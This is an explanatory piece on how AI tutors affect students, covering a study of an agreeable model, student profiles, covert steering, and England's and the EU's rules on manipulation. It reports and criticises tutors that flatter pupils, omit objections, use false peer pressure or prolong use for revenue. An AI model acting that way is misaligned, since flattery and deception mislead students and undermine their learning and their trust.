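The study suggests how an agreeable tutor might affect students' judgement. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Cheng and colleagues report that the agreeable model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective. A tutor that praises an essay on nuclear power without raising the best objection would leave a student with a similarly narrow view, even if everything it said was true. But a teacher usually reads the essay too, and may raise the objection.

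### Seeing, correcting and switching off a profile

A student can't disagree with an assumption she doesn't know the tutor has made. If her profile lists fractions as a weakness and the tutor gives her a run of easy problems, she may conclude that the course is easy. *Beyond personalization* (Verghis, Jose and colleagues, 2025), an opinion article without data of its own, argues that few students can see how a system arrives at its recommendations or have the tools to challenge them. It also names exceptions, such as the course platforms edX and FutureLearn, which let learners override suggestions.

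Students benefit in different ways from being able to see, correct and switch off the profile an AI tutor keeps on them. If a student can see a note that she struggles with fractions, she can understand why she is getting easy problems. If she can correct the note, she can get harder ones. If she can switch the profile off, she can ask the same question without it and compare the answers.

Students cannot fully control how an AI tutor adapts to them. ChatGPT users can read and correct a summary of what it has stored about them, but even with memory switched off, a model can still estimate a student's level from her writing. Students may also misuse the controls. A student who wants less work could describe herself as a beginner, and one who overestimates her ability could delete an accurate note about her level. The tutor could test such claims with a short problem, which would also help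 the student judge her own level.

Showing students their profiles can also do harm. "Gives up easily" might be a useful prediction for a tutor, but a 13-year-old who reads it may come to believe it. It would be better to record what happened, such as "stopped after one attempt on three of the last five problems". The student can check this, and it may no longer be true next week. If a school wouldn't be comfortable showing a note to the student or her parents, that is a reason not to store it.

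### Steering learners without telling them

If a tutor secretly steers a student and her scores rise, someone who cares only about results might not object. Teachers often steer pupils without telling them, for instance by asking a shy pupil a question they know she can answer. Explaining the reason would embarrass her and spoil the effect.

One practical reply is that nobody can correct a mistaken assumption that stays hidden, and an average gain can conceal students whom the system has misjudged. A second reply, which would apply even if the system were always right, is that a student has an interest in understanding and influencing her own education, and secret steering treats her as something to adjust. This interest grows with age. A seven-year-old needs her parents and teachers to weigh up a teaching method for her, but a 17-year-old can often do it herself.

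A useful test is whether the student would still accept the method if she found out about it. Most students wouldn't mind learning that an AI tutor had picked a harder problem because they were ready for it, but they would have good reason to mind if it had falsely told them that all their classmates had finished. Giving a shy pupil an easy question probably passes, since she might well be grateful later. So a tutor needn't explain every choice at the time, but it should answer honestly when a student asks, and it shouldn't use methods that depend on deceiving her.

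Verghis and colleagues worry that rewards such as badges and progress bars encourage students to comply rather than to be curious, and that this can weaken their own motivation. A student can see a badge but may not know that the company chose it to keep her on the app for longer.

### Standards in England and the EU

The UK government has included some of these distinctions in its guidance for England. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards for developers and schools, and an update on 19 January 2026 added sections on cognitive development and manipulation. In the department's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the minister said that pupils learn when they make a genuine effort to answer a question before getting help.

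Under the standards, a tutor should therefore start with hints or partial steps, ask the learner for input, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Products should also detect and report "cognitive offloading", such as when a pupil clicks a button to reveal the solution or pastes text into an answer box. Switching from a tutoring mode to one that gives solutions more freely should require extra effort or a teacher's approval.

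These rules limit a pupil's choice to protect her learning, and the chess experiment gives some support for that. They may be too strict for novices who need a full worked example, because under the standards products shouldn't show one by default, except in specific cases such as reviewing prior knowledge. A pupil can also easily get round the rules if any number she types counts as an attempt.

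The reports on offloading go to teachers, which helps them notice when a pupil relies on the tutor too much but doesn't teach the pupil to notice it herself. Showing her the same figures and letting her set a target for the following week would do more for her self-regulation.

The standards on manipulation rule out flattery, deception, unjustified confidence, and the use of guilt or fear to motivate. One of their examples of unacceptable pressure is telling a pupil that her peers have already completed a task. Products also shouldn't prolong use to increase engagement or revenue. Unlike Verghis and colleagues, the Department for Education accepts badges if they are transparent, low-stakes and educationally justified.

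The EU's AI Act also bans manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An AI tutor that flatters a pupil about her essay would fall short of the English standards but probably wouldn't break the EU ban. Unlike the Act, the English standards are guidance rather than law, although they also list laws that suppliers must follow.

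It isn't yet clear how much the standards have changed products. When they came out, Davies (2026) suspected in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many tools in schools would not yet meet them. The Department for Education has since worked with the University of Oxford to collect examples of what the standards mean in practice, according to the university's *Call for Submissions*.

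The standards cover an AI tutor's assumptions about pupils in less detail. Under the standards, products should remember what pupils write only if it is directly relevant to their learning or needed for monitoring, and should give them a privacy notice in language suited to their age. The standards also refer to data protection law, which requires organisations to tell people about automated decision-making, including profiling. But they don't explicitly require products to let pupils view, correct or switch off their profiles. A pupil whose profile wrongly shows that she struggles with fractions would have to rely on her general data protection rights or persuade a teacher to correct it.
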